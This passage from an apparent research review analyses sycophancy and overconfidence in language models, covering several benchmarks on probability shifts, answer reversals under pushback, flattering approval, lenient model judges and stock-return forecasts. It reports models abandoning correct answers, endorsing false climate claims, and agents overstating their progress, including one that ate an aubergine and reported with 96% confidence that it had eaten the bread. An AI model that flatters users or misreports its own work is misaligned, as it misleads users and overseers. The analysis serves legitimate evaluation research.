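If nearly all founders are sure of success, $L$ is close to 1 and the estimate should stay at about 40%. A wish usually carries even less information than a belief. But a model should take an informed opinion into account, so a test that counts every shift as sycophancy would wrongly penalize even the best possible model.

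Researchers rarely know $L$, and most record something simpler than a probability, such as whether the model changes a factual answer or approves of what the user did. Direct evidence on probabilities comes mainly from two recent studies.

### Probabilities with and without the user's view

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three kinds of judgment: how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. The models first gave a probability based on the evidence alone. They then gave a probability after reading that a named stranger believed the outcome would occur, and again after reading the same belief stated as the user's own ("I believe"). If a stranger's opinion is worth about as much as the user's, the shift caused by the stranger's opinion is a rough estimate of how much the user's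 opinion should change the model's answer.

The study reports average shifts in log-odds. The table converts them, assuming natural logarithms, to show where an estimate of 50% would end up.

| Model | After a stranger's opinion | After the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 48% | 63% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 66% |
| Phi-4-14B | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% | 60% |
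| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52% | 54% |

All six models shifted their estimates toward the user, but by very different amounts. The two small Llama models shifted a lot toward the user but did not shift toward the stranger. GPT-4o-mini shifted almost as far toward the stranger as toward the user, so without that comparison, the researchers would have attributed a shift of ten points to the user instead of two. The results also depend on how the researchers obtained the estimates. When they asked each question five times instead of once, the shift for Llama-3.2-1B fell by more than half on the log-odds scale.

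Atwell and colleagues also check the answers against Bayes' rule. They ask each model for its initial probability of the outcome and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not occur, then calculate what its final answer should be. This calculation leaves out the user's opinion, which amounts to treating it as uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1), so any response to the opinion counts as a departure from the rule.

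By this measure, sycophancy accounted for little of the models' error. Their answers typically missed the benchmark by about 30 points when the prompt contained no opinion and by about 31 when it included the user's. The study stresses that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already gone too far and usually reduced it when the model hadn't gone far enough. The first half of that finding follows from arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already too high always increases its error.

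#### Believers, skeptics and investors

Every opinion in that experiment was that the outcome would happen. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested opinions in both directions on much newer models. The benchmark is mainly about cheating by AI agents, but one of its ten categories asks nine models for forecasts, such as the chance that there will be an approved treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. The models answered seven such questions with no comment from the user, then with a comment from someone in the field who expected the event, and then with one from someone in the field who doubted it. Each prompt ran 100 times.

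Phan and colleagues measure each shift as a share of the distance from the original estimate to 100% or 0%, depending on its direction. An estimate of 40%, for example, can rise by 60 points or fall by 40. Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved only 1% to 7% of that distance toward a believer but 22% to 34% toward a skeptic. Starting from 40%, they would raise the estimate by at most about four points for a believer and lower it by about nine to 14 for a skeptic. DeepSeek moved about half the distance in either direction, so its 40% would become roughly 69% for a believer and 21% for a skeptic.

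Because the first three models respond unequally to hopeful and doubtful users, sycophancy can bias their estimates even when the two kinds of user are equally common. On these questions, the bias would be toward "no".

It is less clear how much of the movement is a mistake, because the user in the Alzheimer's question claims to work in neuroscience and their opinion should count for something. At a starting estimate of 40%, the shifts toward a skeptic imply likelihood ratios of about 1.5 to 1.9. That seems reasonable for an expert, but if so, it is more surprising that these models moved so little for a believer with the same credentials. DeepSeek's shifts imply ratios of about 2.4 to 3.6, which is a lot of weight for one sentence from a stranger who gives no reasons.

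These results can't show how common the problem is either. Phan and colleagues chose the seven questions because models had moved in both directions on them in earlier screening.

Another question in the same category resembles the example of the founder and the short seller. The user is thinking of investing in an AI company, says the bet fails if the "AI bubble" bursts, and asks how likely that is within five years. A sycophantic model would lower its estimate. Phan and colleagues also tried a mirrored version in which the user is a short seller. A sycophantic model should raise its estimate for this user, but every model lowered it there too. Something other than sycophancy must therefore explain at least part of the drop, so only the difference between the two versions would measure sycophancy.

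#### Does it matter whom the question is about?

By contrast, the perspective test in *OptimismBench* seems to be evidence against sycophancy, as Cho and Koshiyama argue. Changing "a person" to "you" or "your friend" moved the results by less than two points.

The test is weak because nobody in it states a wish or a belief, so the model has no stated view of, for example, an online shop to move toward. It might infer that people want their friends to succeed, but the benchmark's outside-observer prompt discourages it from adjusting its estimate to match.

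The pronouns are also a problem. In a prompt addressed to a model, "you" most naturally refers to the model and "your friend" to the model's friend, so the user may not appear in the scenario at all. A better test would have the user say "I'm thinking of selling online and I'm sure it will pay", and compare the answer with the one given to a user who is sure it won't. The published test also covered only two models.

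### Changing a factual answer

There is much more evidence on factual answers than on probabilities. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues found that models adjusted their judgments to users' preferences and changed their answers when users disagreed. The models it tested are now several generations old. *A Rational Analysis* also summarises later work by Wang and colleagues, in which users stated a wrong answer as their own belief. Models from seven families agreed with them 63.7% of the time on average.

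A model can change its answer without moving toward the user's view. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which the user asked "are you sure?" without proposing another answer, and the models changed 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The question does hint at doubt, but a model that changes its answer so easily may just have been unsure of it.

These tests can also count good changes of answer together with bad ones. *SycEval*, a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues, challenges answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly strong rebuttals, the last of which includes a made-up citation. According to *FIGS* (2026), its overall sycophancy rate includes changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong. A model that corrects a mistake when a user points it out therefore gets a worse score.

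Whether pushback does harm depends on the balance between the two kinds of change. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the share of right answers that the model abandons, and $r$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Pushback lowers accuracy if

$$a\,c > (1-a)\,r.$$

A model that starts at 60% accuracy loses 12 points if it abandons a fifth of its right answers, but it gains them back if it also corrects 30% of its wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when replies were too short for models to finish reasoning, yielding on right answers and correcting wrong ones behaved like a single tendency to change the answer. Self-correction became the larger effect when models had enough space to reason.

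#### The climate report

*Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, describes a large test in which researchers challenged 15 models' correct answers to climate questions. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed expertise and presented fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned correct answers, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. Overall accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026).

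That fall means the models abandoned about a third of the answers they had right at first, and about a quarter at the first objection. The lead author told UN News that models reverse themselves in eight out of ten cases of pushback, which might suggest a much higher rate.

The researchers challenged only correct answers, so any change could only lower the models' accuracy. Challenging the wrong answers too could not have made up for the loss. The models get about 90% of climate questions right in English, according to Euronews' *Can we trust AI to guide climate policy?* (2026). On a similar set of questions, abandoning a third of the right answers would lower accuracy by 30 percentage points, while correcting every wrong answer would raise it by only 10.

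When a user first objects to an established scientific fact by saying "I don't think that's right", the objection is almost no evidence against the fact. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answer, and a user is 1.5 times as likely to object if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The model's confidence should fall to about 93%, which is far too small a drop to change the answer.

#### Is it about the user?

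Models may give too much weight to claims in general, not only to the user's. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers added a claim for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and search tools far more often than either. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

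Some prompts in the experiment also said that the user would see the reply, while others said that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. Training on human approval could still have caused this behaviour, because a habit learned that way could persist even when the user won't see the reply.

A low sycophancy score can mean that a model rarely changes its answer. In a further comparison, the model had originally got half of the questions wrong, and for those the added claim was correct. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Opus 5 is much harder for a mistaken user to mislead, but it also fails to adopt most good corrections and distinguishes less between a user's hunch and a credible source.

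### Approval and praise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied a different kind of sycophancy, in which a model approves of what users have done. They gave 11 models three sets of prompts that asked for advice or described the user's actions. On 3,027 ordinary requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action on average 47% more than human advisers did.

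The best-known result comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and in 51% of cases the models told the writer they weren't. Random guessing would produce about the same rate, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models sided with the user or judged badly. Testing posts whose writers the community had cleared would help, because a model that sides with the user would almost never blame them. It would also help to have the other person in the dispute tell the story.

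The third set had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as deceiving someone. The models endorsed 47% of the statements on which they explicitly took a side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly 10% of the full set. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings also hold under broader definitions that include implicit approval.

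They then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt more strongly that they were in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the model's replies as better and trusted it more.

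The best-known case outside the laboratory was also about praise. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update the following week, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI describes the withdrawn version as overly flattering or agreeable, and attributes this to focusing too much on short-term feedback from users. OpenAI's account contains no measurements of sycophancy, and a model could call a business plan brilliant while giving it a 20% chance of success, so we can't tell from it whether the update also made the model's probabilities more hopeful.

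### Advice about money

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that investors' enthusiasm did not weaken models' warnings about fraudulent investments. In 3,360 conversations, seven models advised on investments, some sound and some fraudulent. Half of the conversations opened with a neutral request for an honest assessment. The other half opened with an enthusiastic investor, which gave the model both a belief and a hope to agree with. On fraudulent investments, the models' warnings averaged 4.57 out of 5 for neutral investors and 4.64 for enthusiastic ones.

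When the user then pressed the point, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by 2.33 points, while those of Claude and Gemini became slightly stronger. The models switched to endorsing a fraud in only nine of 3,350 observations. Among people who played the same advisory role, 13% to 14% endorsed fraudulent investments before facing any pressure.

These results are good, but they come from a kind of case in which sycophancy can barely change the model's estimate. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a scheme is a fraud and treats the investor's enthusiasm as evidence against this, with a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Its estimate falls only to 97%, and its warning stays just as strong. If it starts at 60%, the same mistake lowers its estimate to 35%, and it tells the investor that the scheme is probably honest.

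How a user's views enter the conversation may also matter. In tests of AI agents on financial tasks, *The Price of Agreement* (2026) found that direct rebuttals of a correct answer reduced performance only slightly or modestly, while personal information about the user that conflicted with the correct answer reduced it much more. A founder whose hopes for the company are already in the model's notes may therefore get a more distorted answer, even without arguing, than one who openly objects.

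## Do models grade work too generously?

Developers often use one language model, which researchers call a judge, to check another's work, because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. The judge usually has no information about whose work it is reading, so any generosity is toward the work, whereas the praise in the previous section was toward the user.

A judge that accepts or rejects work can err by rejecting good work or accepting bad work. A lenient judge rarely rejects good work but often accepts bad work, and a strict judge does the reverse, so measuring leniency requires both error rates.

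### Feedback on student programs

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models recognise valid and invalid feedback on student code. Fourteen models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether every piece of feedback was valid, and human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges correctly identified over 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

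Suppose a judge recognises exactly 96% of valid outputs and 25% of invalid ones. If a share $g$ of a system's outputs is valid, the judge passes

$$0.96\,g + 0.75\,(1-g).$$

A system that is right half the time therefore appears to be right about 86% of the time. Raising its true accuracy from 50% to 60% would raise its apparent accuracy by only two points, so two systems with similar scores can differ greatly in quality.

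This is hard to detect from the judge's accuracy. When 90% of outputs are valid, the judge is right about 89% of the time, which is high but slightly below the 90% that a program would score by accepting everything.

Whether a judge's pass rate is too high also depends on the mix of good and bad work. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 53.5% of invalid feedback, the highest rate of the 14 judges, but 83.8% of valid feedback, the lowest. The table applies both judges' rates to three invented systems.

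| Outputs that are valid | Pass rate from the typical judge | Pass rate from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 65% |
| 75% | 91% | 74% |
| 95% | 95% | 82% |

Gemini looks lenient when half the outputs are valid, accurate when three quarters are, and strict when nearly all are. About 92.5% of the expert-labelled feedback was valid, so the typical judge's pass rates were only slightly too high. In the largest single error, a judge was too strict, passing 75.2% of one model's feedback when 92.8% was valid.

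#### Letting a minority veto

A majority vote among the judges doesn't remove leniency that most of them share. Jain and colleagues instead treated feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges rejected it. After they repaired missing and badly formatted answers, the largest error in any model's estimated pass rate was 2.8 points with this minority veto, compared with 4.8 points with a simple majority.

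The veto works because a lenient judge's rejections are more informative than its acceptances. At the rates above, the judge is about six times as likely to reject invalid feedback as valid feedback (25% against 4%), but only 1.3 times as likely to accept valid feedback as invalid feedback (96% against 75%). If the judges made independent mistakes, one rejection would outweigh seven acceptances. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, an item rejected by three of 14 judges would then probably be invalid, which is close to the threshold of four that worked best.

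The veto still missed most of the invalid feedback. It caught 30.9%, up from 19.2% with a majority vote, so a system that is right half the time would still appear to be right about 82% of the time. More than a quarter of the invalid items got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch them. Choosing the threshold of four also required human labels.

### Agents that report success too early

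Computer-use agents are programs that operate websites, phones and desktop software for a user. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 runs by such agents. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots, along with the agent's written reasoning and actions, and decided whether the agent had completed the task.

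The agents succeeded in 43% of the runs. The last column below shows the success rate each judge would have reported, calculated from its two recognition rates.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Implied success rate (true rate 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 46% |
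| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 36% |

Most of the 27 judges were lenient, like the three at the top. A smaller group, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, was strict, and a few of the most accurate judges were nearly balanced. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one, and accepting an unfinished task accounted for two thirds of all errors. GPT-5.2's rates imply that about 70% of its errors were successful runs it rejected, so Sun and colleagues can't be right that accepting unfinished tasks was the leading error of every judge.

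The judges relied heavily on the agent's account of what it had done. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that wrongly says it has finished can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show otherwise.

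This was clearest on 284 especially hard runs, most of which the human labellers had disagreed on. Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 1.5% of the failures there, and even Claude Opus 4.8 caught only about 70%. A majority vote among the top three judges improved accuracy by only about a point, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

When developers use a judge's verdicts to train another model, leniency can reward wrong answers. The judges in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) accepted 62% to 87% of answers at their default thresholds and rewarded 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. Cutting the acceptance rate of the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma judges to 35% required thresholds of 0.97 to 0.998 for the probability that an answer was correct. These judges assigned probabilities near 1 to many of the answers they accepted, so raising the threshold also rejected a lot of correct work.

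### Strict judges and changing standards

Model judges can also be too harsh. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, human raters accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and a model judge accepted only 62%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers people considered correct and accepted about 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were accurate but not specific enough for the judge.

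In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam using the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis. It gave consistently higher scores than the human examining committee and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had found. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German law, however, the model judge's average score was only 0.01 points below that of human reviewers who marked the work blind.

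Several studies found that models grade essays and other written work more harshly than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with human raters on seven sets of graded work, including learners' essays, dialogues and chatbot replies. On six of the seven, all three models gave lower average scores than the human raters. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Kundu and Barbosa in which models gave essays lower scores than human graders did. These lower scores aren't necessarily mistakes, because the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions that the models had no access to.

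Different models, and different versions of the same model, can grade the same essays more or less harshly. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,377 essays. On a Brazilian exam marked out of 1,000, the most generous judge's average score was 219 points higher than the harshest judge's. Scores also shifted in all five comparisons between versions of a model, by up to 133 points. A school that has checked one version of its grader therefore can't assume that an updated version will grade to the same standard.

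How generously a model grades depends just as much on the prompt. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that GLM-4-32B's marks on computer-science exams were half a point too high on average with a neutral prompt. When the prompt described the grader as "lenient", the marks averaged 5.0 points too high, and with "strict" they averaged 9.4 points too low. With "rigorous", which most people would take to mean nearly the same as "strict", the average error was almost zero.

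Models can also bunch their marks in the middle of the scale, much as a hedging forecaster stays too close to 50%. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wetzler and colleagues in which models marked weak psychology essays more generously than instructors did, and strong ones more harshly. Whether such a grader is too generous or too harsh on average depends on the mix of essays, so an average error close to zero, like the one in German law, doesn't rule out this pattern.

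### Peer reviews written by models

The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes reviews and numerical scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so a model's scores can be compared with those of human reviewers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. On a scale from 1 to 10, it scored papers with little sign of AI-written text about 1.6 points higher than the human reviewers did, and papers with more AI-written text about 2.2 points higher.

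Nearly all of GPT-4o's scores were between 6 and 7, regardless of the paper's quality. Among accepted papers, the gap with human reviewers was only about 0.7 points and was no larger for papers with AI-written text. The larger gap for such papers in the full sample therefore probably arose because they were weaker on average, not because GPT-4o recognised and favoured AI writing.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave higher scores to model-written papers than to matched human-written ones. In the 15 pairs where the models' preference was strongest, people more often chose the human-written paper. But choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also selects the models' largest mistakes, so this check probably exaggerates how much people and models disagree.

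GPT-4o was much harsher when it made the final decision than its generous review scores would suggest. Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked whether each paper should be accepted. It accepted 44, all of which were among the 107 that the conference had accepted.

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on 300 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. The conference had rejected a third of the papers, accepted a third for poster sessions, and chosen a third for talks, its highest category. The table shows the median scores on a scale from 0 to 10.

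| Conference decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini gave generous scores to all three groups. GPT-5.4 and Claude were close to the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters but scored talks significantly lower. Part of that difference may arise because the conference chose talks partly by their human scores. Some of those papers had probably been lucky with their reviewers, so an equally sound set of new reviews would give them lower scores on average. The same effect should make new reviews of rejected papers look generous, so it is more reassuring that GPT-5.4 and Claude closely matched the human scores on those papers.

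The written comments vary by model too. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model, and 44 of 192 by humans. Generous reviewing was common among the models tested, but it isn't a fixed property of language models.

### Predicting their own success

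A model can also overrate its own work. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) had five models answer 10,000 reasoning questions and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. All five overestimated it, by about 20 to 60 percentage points. GPT-3.5 was right 35% of the time but gave an average confidence of 94%, while OpenAI's o1 was right 73% of the time and gave 95%. People who answered a subset of the questions were right 66% of the time and estimated 70%.

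Part of this overconfidence comes from the format. Someone choosing the likelier of two answers should never be less than 50% sure, which leaves more room for overestimates than for underestimates. The models in this study are also old, so the size of their errors is weak evidence about current models.

Agents' predictions about whole tasks are a better test, because the chance of success can range from 0% to 100%. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a separate agent running the same model inspected the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

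| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Hedging can't explain average estimates above 50% when the success rates were far below it. Favouring one's own work can't explain them either. GPT rated its own code higher than other models' code, but Gemini rated GPT's code higher than its own, and the estimates were too high in both cases.

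The error in the models' estimates of success depended on when they were asked. Before any work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99%. When agents inspected work in progress, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, which was below its true success rate. But the estimates fell slightly more on tasks that Claude went on to solve than on those it failed, so the decline wasn't a useful warning of failure.

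Kaddour and colleagues also told the agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate. This lowered GPT's estimates by about 11 or 12 points whether the code was right or wrong, so GPT became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed attempts and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. Those two models may have found real problems, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

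Newer models have similar trouble judging physical tasks. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before starting a task, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly all of its requirements. The researchers had secretly programmed some actions to fail, for example by making the agent drop an object, so part of this optimism was due to problems the models could not have foreseen.

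That excuse doesn't apply to the models' reports of what they had already done. Late in the tasks, all eight models overestimated their progress by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. In one run, an agent that was supposed to wash and then eat some bread picked up an aubergine and ate it instead. It inferred that it had eaten the bread and reported with 96% confidence that it had made progress. Such false reports of progress also made the models more confident that they would complete the whole task.

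### When typing errors look like bias

Noise in the text a judge reads can also push its verdicts in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, studied judges that look for social stereotypes. One passage, for example, described two employees, one of whom was exhausted by noon. The judge had to decide whether the passage supported naming the first employee, the second or neither as the one who lacked stamina. The researchers counted naming either employee as a biased verdict, because it drew a conclusion about one of them.

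They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words in 3,822 such passages and compared each judge's verdicts with those it gave on the clean text. Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only two from biased to neutral. This raised the share of passages it called biased from about 45% to 51%, although their meaning hadn't changed. The corresponding counts were 112 and 20 for Qwen3-8B, and 31 and 9 for Gemma-4-12B. For GPT-5.4 they were 30 and 24, a difference small enough to be chance.

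Ryu and colleagues suggest that to call a passage neutral, a judge has to take in all of it and see that it supports neither person. But a single readable fragment, such as a name near the word "exhausted", can be enough for the judge to choose one of them. Typing errors make the whole passage harder to follow but leave some fragments intact, so a judge that struggles with the text tends to pick a person.

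A confused judge guessing at random would still produce some imbalance, because two of the three answers name a person. Given how many passages Llama originally called neutral, random guessing would produce about 2.5 changes toward bias for every change away from it. That could explain most of Gemma's imbalance but not Llama's ratio of 120 to one. A judge might also match a misspelled name to the nearest option without relying on a stereotype, but the experiment didn't test this. Whatever the cause, an audit with a weak judge would find more bias in messy social-media posts than in the same posts with the spelling corrected.

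## Are models too optimistic about companies and markets?

Shares gain value on average, so a model that expects them to rise isn't necessarily too optimistic. It is too optimistic only if its forecasts tend to exceed the shares' later returns, or the returns that past data give reason to expect. The simplest way to test this is to give a model only a stock's past returns and ask for a forecast.

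### Forecasts from past returns

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used 100 months between 1926 and 2023 and 100 stocks for each month, split equally among ten size groups. GPT-4o received up to ten years of monthly returns for each stock, without a company name or dates, and forecast the next month's return.

The past returns averaged 1.4% a month, and the stocks earned 1.15% the following month. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.2%. Compounded over a year, the forecast rate would be a gain of about 30%, compared with about 15% at the rate the stocks earned.

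Chen, Green and colleagues report that both gaps are statistically significant. But the gap between forecasts and outcomes is less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent cases, because the cases come from only 100 months and stocks in the same month tend to rise and fall together. If the average return varies by six points from month to month, an average over 100 months is accurate only to within about 1.2 points either way. The gap between forecasts and past returns is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the market did next. Averaging the numbers in each prompt would have given forecasts 0.8 points lower.

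Part of the excess comes from a floor at zero. Only 0.45% of the forecasts were negative. A floor is reasonable, because few people would hold a stock they expected to lose money, but a forecaster who raises the lowest forecasts also has to lower the highest ones to keep the average right. Suppose three stocks have averaged −1%, 1% and 3% a month, and the differences are mostly luck. Raising the lowest forecast to 0% lifts the average from 1% to 1.33%, unless the highest is also lowered to 2%. The floor can't explain the whole excess, because GPT-4o's median forecast was also above the median past average, and a floor at zero doesn't change a positive median.

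In a revised version of *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a smaller sample to save money for other checks.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-months | 10,000 | 500 |
| Average past return | 1.4% | 1.38% |
| Average return in the next month | 1.15% | 1.12% |
| Average forecast | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Outcomes inside the 80% interval | 76.9% | 69.3% |
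| Outcomes above it | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| Outcomes below it | 10.4% | 11.4% |

In the smaller sample, the gap between forecasts and outcomes is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11), but the gap between forecasts and past returns remains significant. GPT-4o's forecasts exceeded the past average most for stocks with poor records and least for stocks with good ones. A forecaster who adjusts every forecast toward a typical return, but sets that return too high, would produce the same pattern.

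The 80% intervals come from two further questions in the same prompt. GPT-4o gave a low figure, with a one-in-ten chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure, with a one-in-ten chance that it would be higher. In the 2024 version, both figures were too low compared with the past returns in the prompt, even though the central forecast was too high. GPT-4o's forecasts were therefore optimistic about the expected return but cautious about how bad or good a month could be.

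The intervals were too narrow because the high figure was further off than the low one. In the 2025 version, the low figures were close to the historical ones, but the high figures still underestimated very good months. Finance executives do much worse on a similar task. Chen, Green and colleagues cite a survey in which executives' 80% intervals for the whole market contained the outcome only 36% of the time.

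Forecasts over longer periods were far more optimistic. GPT-4o's forecasts of the average monthly return over the next ten years averaged 4.11%. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to about $126,000 in ten years, compared with about $5,200 at the past monthly average of 1.38%. GPT-4o also gave higher forecasts when it was given a chart of returns than when it was given a chart of prices.

### Expecting trends to continue

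A forecaster who extrapolates expects recent returns to continue. But over a few weeks, individual stocks that recently rose tend to fall back a little, and those that recently fell tend to recover.

Chen, Green and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how they expected them to perform the following week. GPT-4o was given 12 weeks of returns for each stock, but no names. It weighted the latest week's return more than ten times as heavily as the previous week's, compared with about three times for people. Because returns in the contests partly reversed, stocks that GPT-4o ranked highly tended to do slightly worse afterward.

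A ranking of companies can't be optimistic overall, because moving one company up moves another down. But when a model forecasts returns, extrapolation makes its forecasts too high after a rise and too low after a fall. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) estimates that, for unnamed stocks from the S&P 500 index of large US companies, each extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the forecast for the next month by 0.394 percentage points.

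Suppose a sound forecast is always 1%, and a model adds 0.394 points for every point last month's return was above 1% and subtracts 0.394 for every point it was below. The model forecasts 4.9% after a gain of 11%, which is 3.9 points too high, and −2.9% after a loss of 9%, which is 3.9 points too low. If such gains and losses are equally common, the errors average zero. But the model would look optimistic if tested during a long rise in the market and pessimistic if tested during a crash.

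Combining extrapolation with a floor at zero does make forecasts too high on average. The same model would forecast 0% after the loss, an error of only −1 point, while its error after the gain would still be +3.9 points. Its average forecast would be about 1.5 points too high. If GPT-4o extrapolated this way from its ten-year histories, this could explain part of its optimism. GPT-4o also gave recent gains more weight than recent losses in the Forcerank contests, which would add to the optimism.

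This extrapolation doesn't seem to depend on the data being about stocks. When Chen, Green and colleagues described the same numbers as changes in a company's cash flow, GPT-4o extrapolated just as much. They also simulated market returns that tended either to continue or to reverse, and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise. It gave the latest month nearly the same positive weight in both cases, although a month of gains should have made it less bullish when returns tended to reverse.

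Three other models, OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o when they forecast the direction of the market. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* found the same tendency in 2026 and used further training to reduce it. These replications make extrapolation the better-established result, but they don't test whether newer models would also forecast 2.2% from a past average of 1.4%.

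### Predicted gains in newer models

*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Models could look up prices, technical indicators and news from before the forecast date, rather than seeing only a list of returns. They then forecast a stock's return over one to 126 trading days. The 396 tasks covered S&P 500 companies, with forecast dates from May 2025 to June 2026.

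The stocks rose in 51% of the tasks, but GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 predicted gains in 69% to 70%. Combining these shares with each model's accuracy shows how one-sided its mistakes were. The last two columns are approximate and assume that no model forecast a return of exactly zero.

| Model | Predicted gains | Correct direction | Rises predicted | Falls predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
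| GPT-5.6 | 69% | 78.2% | 96% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.2% | 79.4% | 98% | 60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 81.6% | nearly 100% | 62% |

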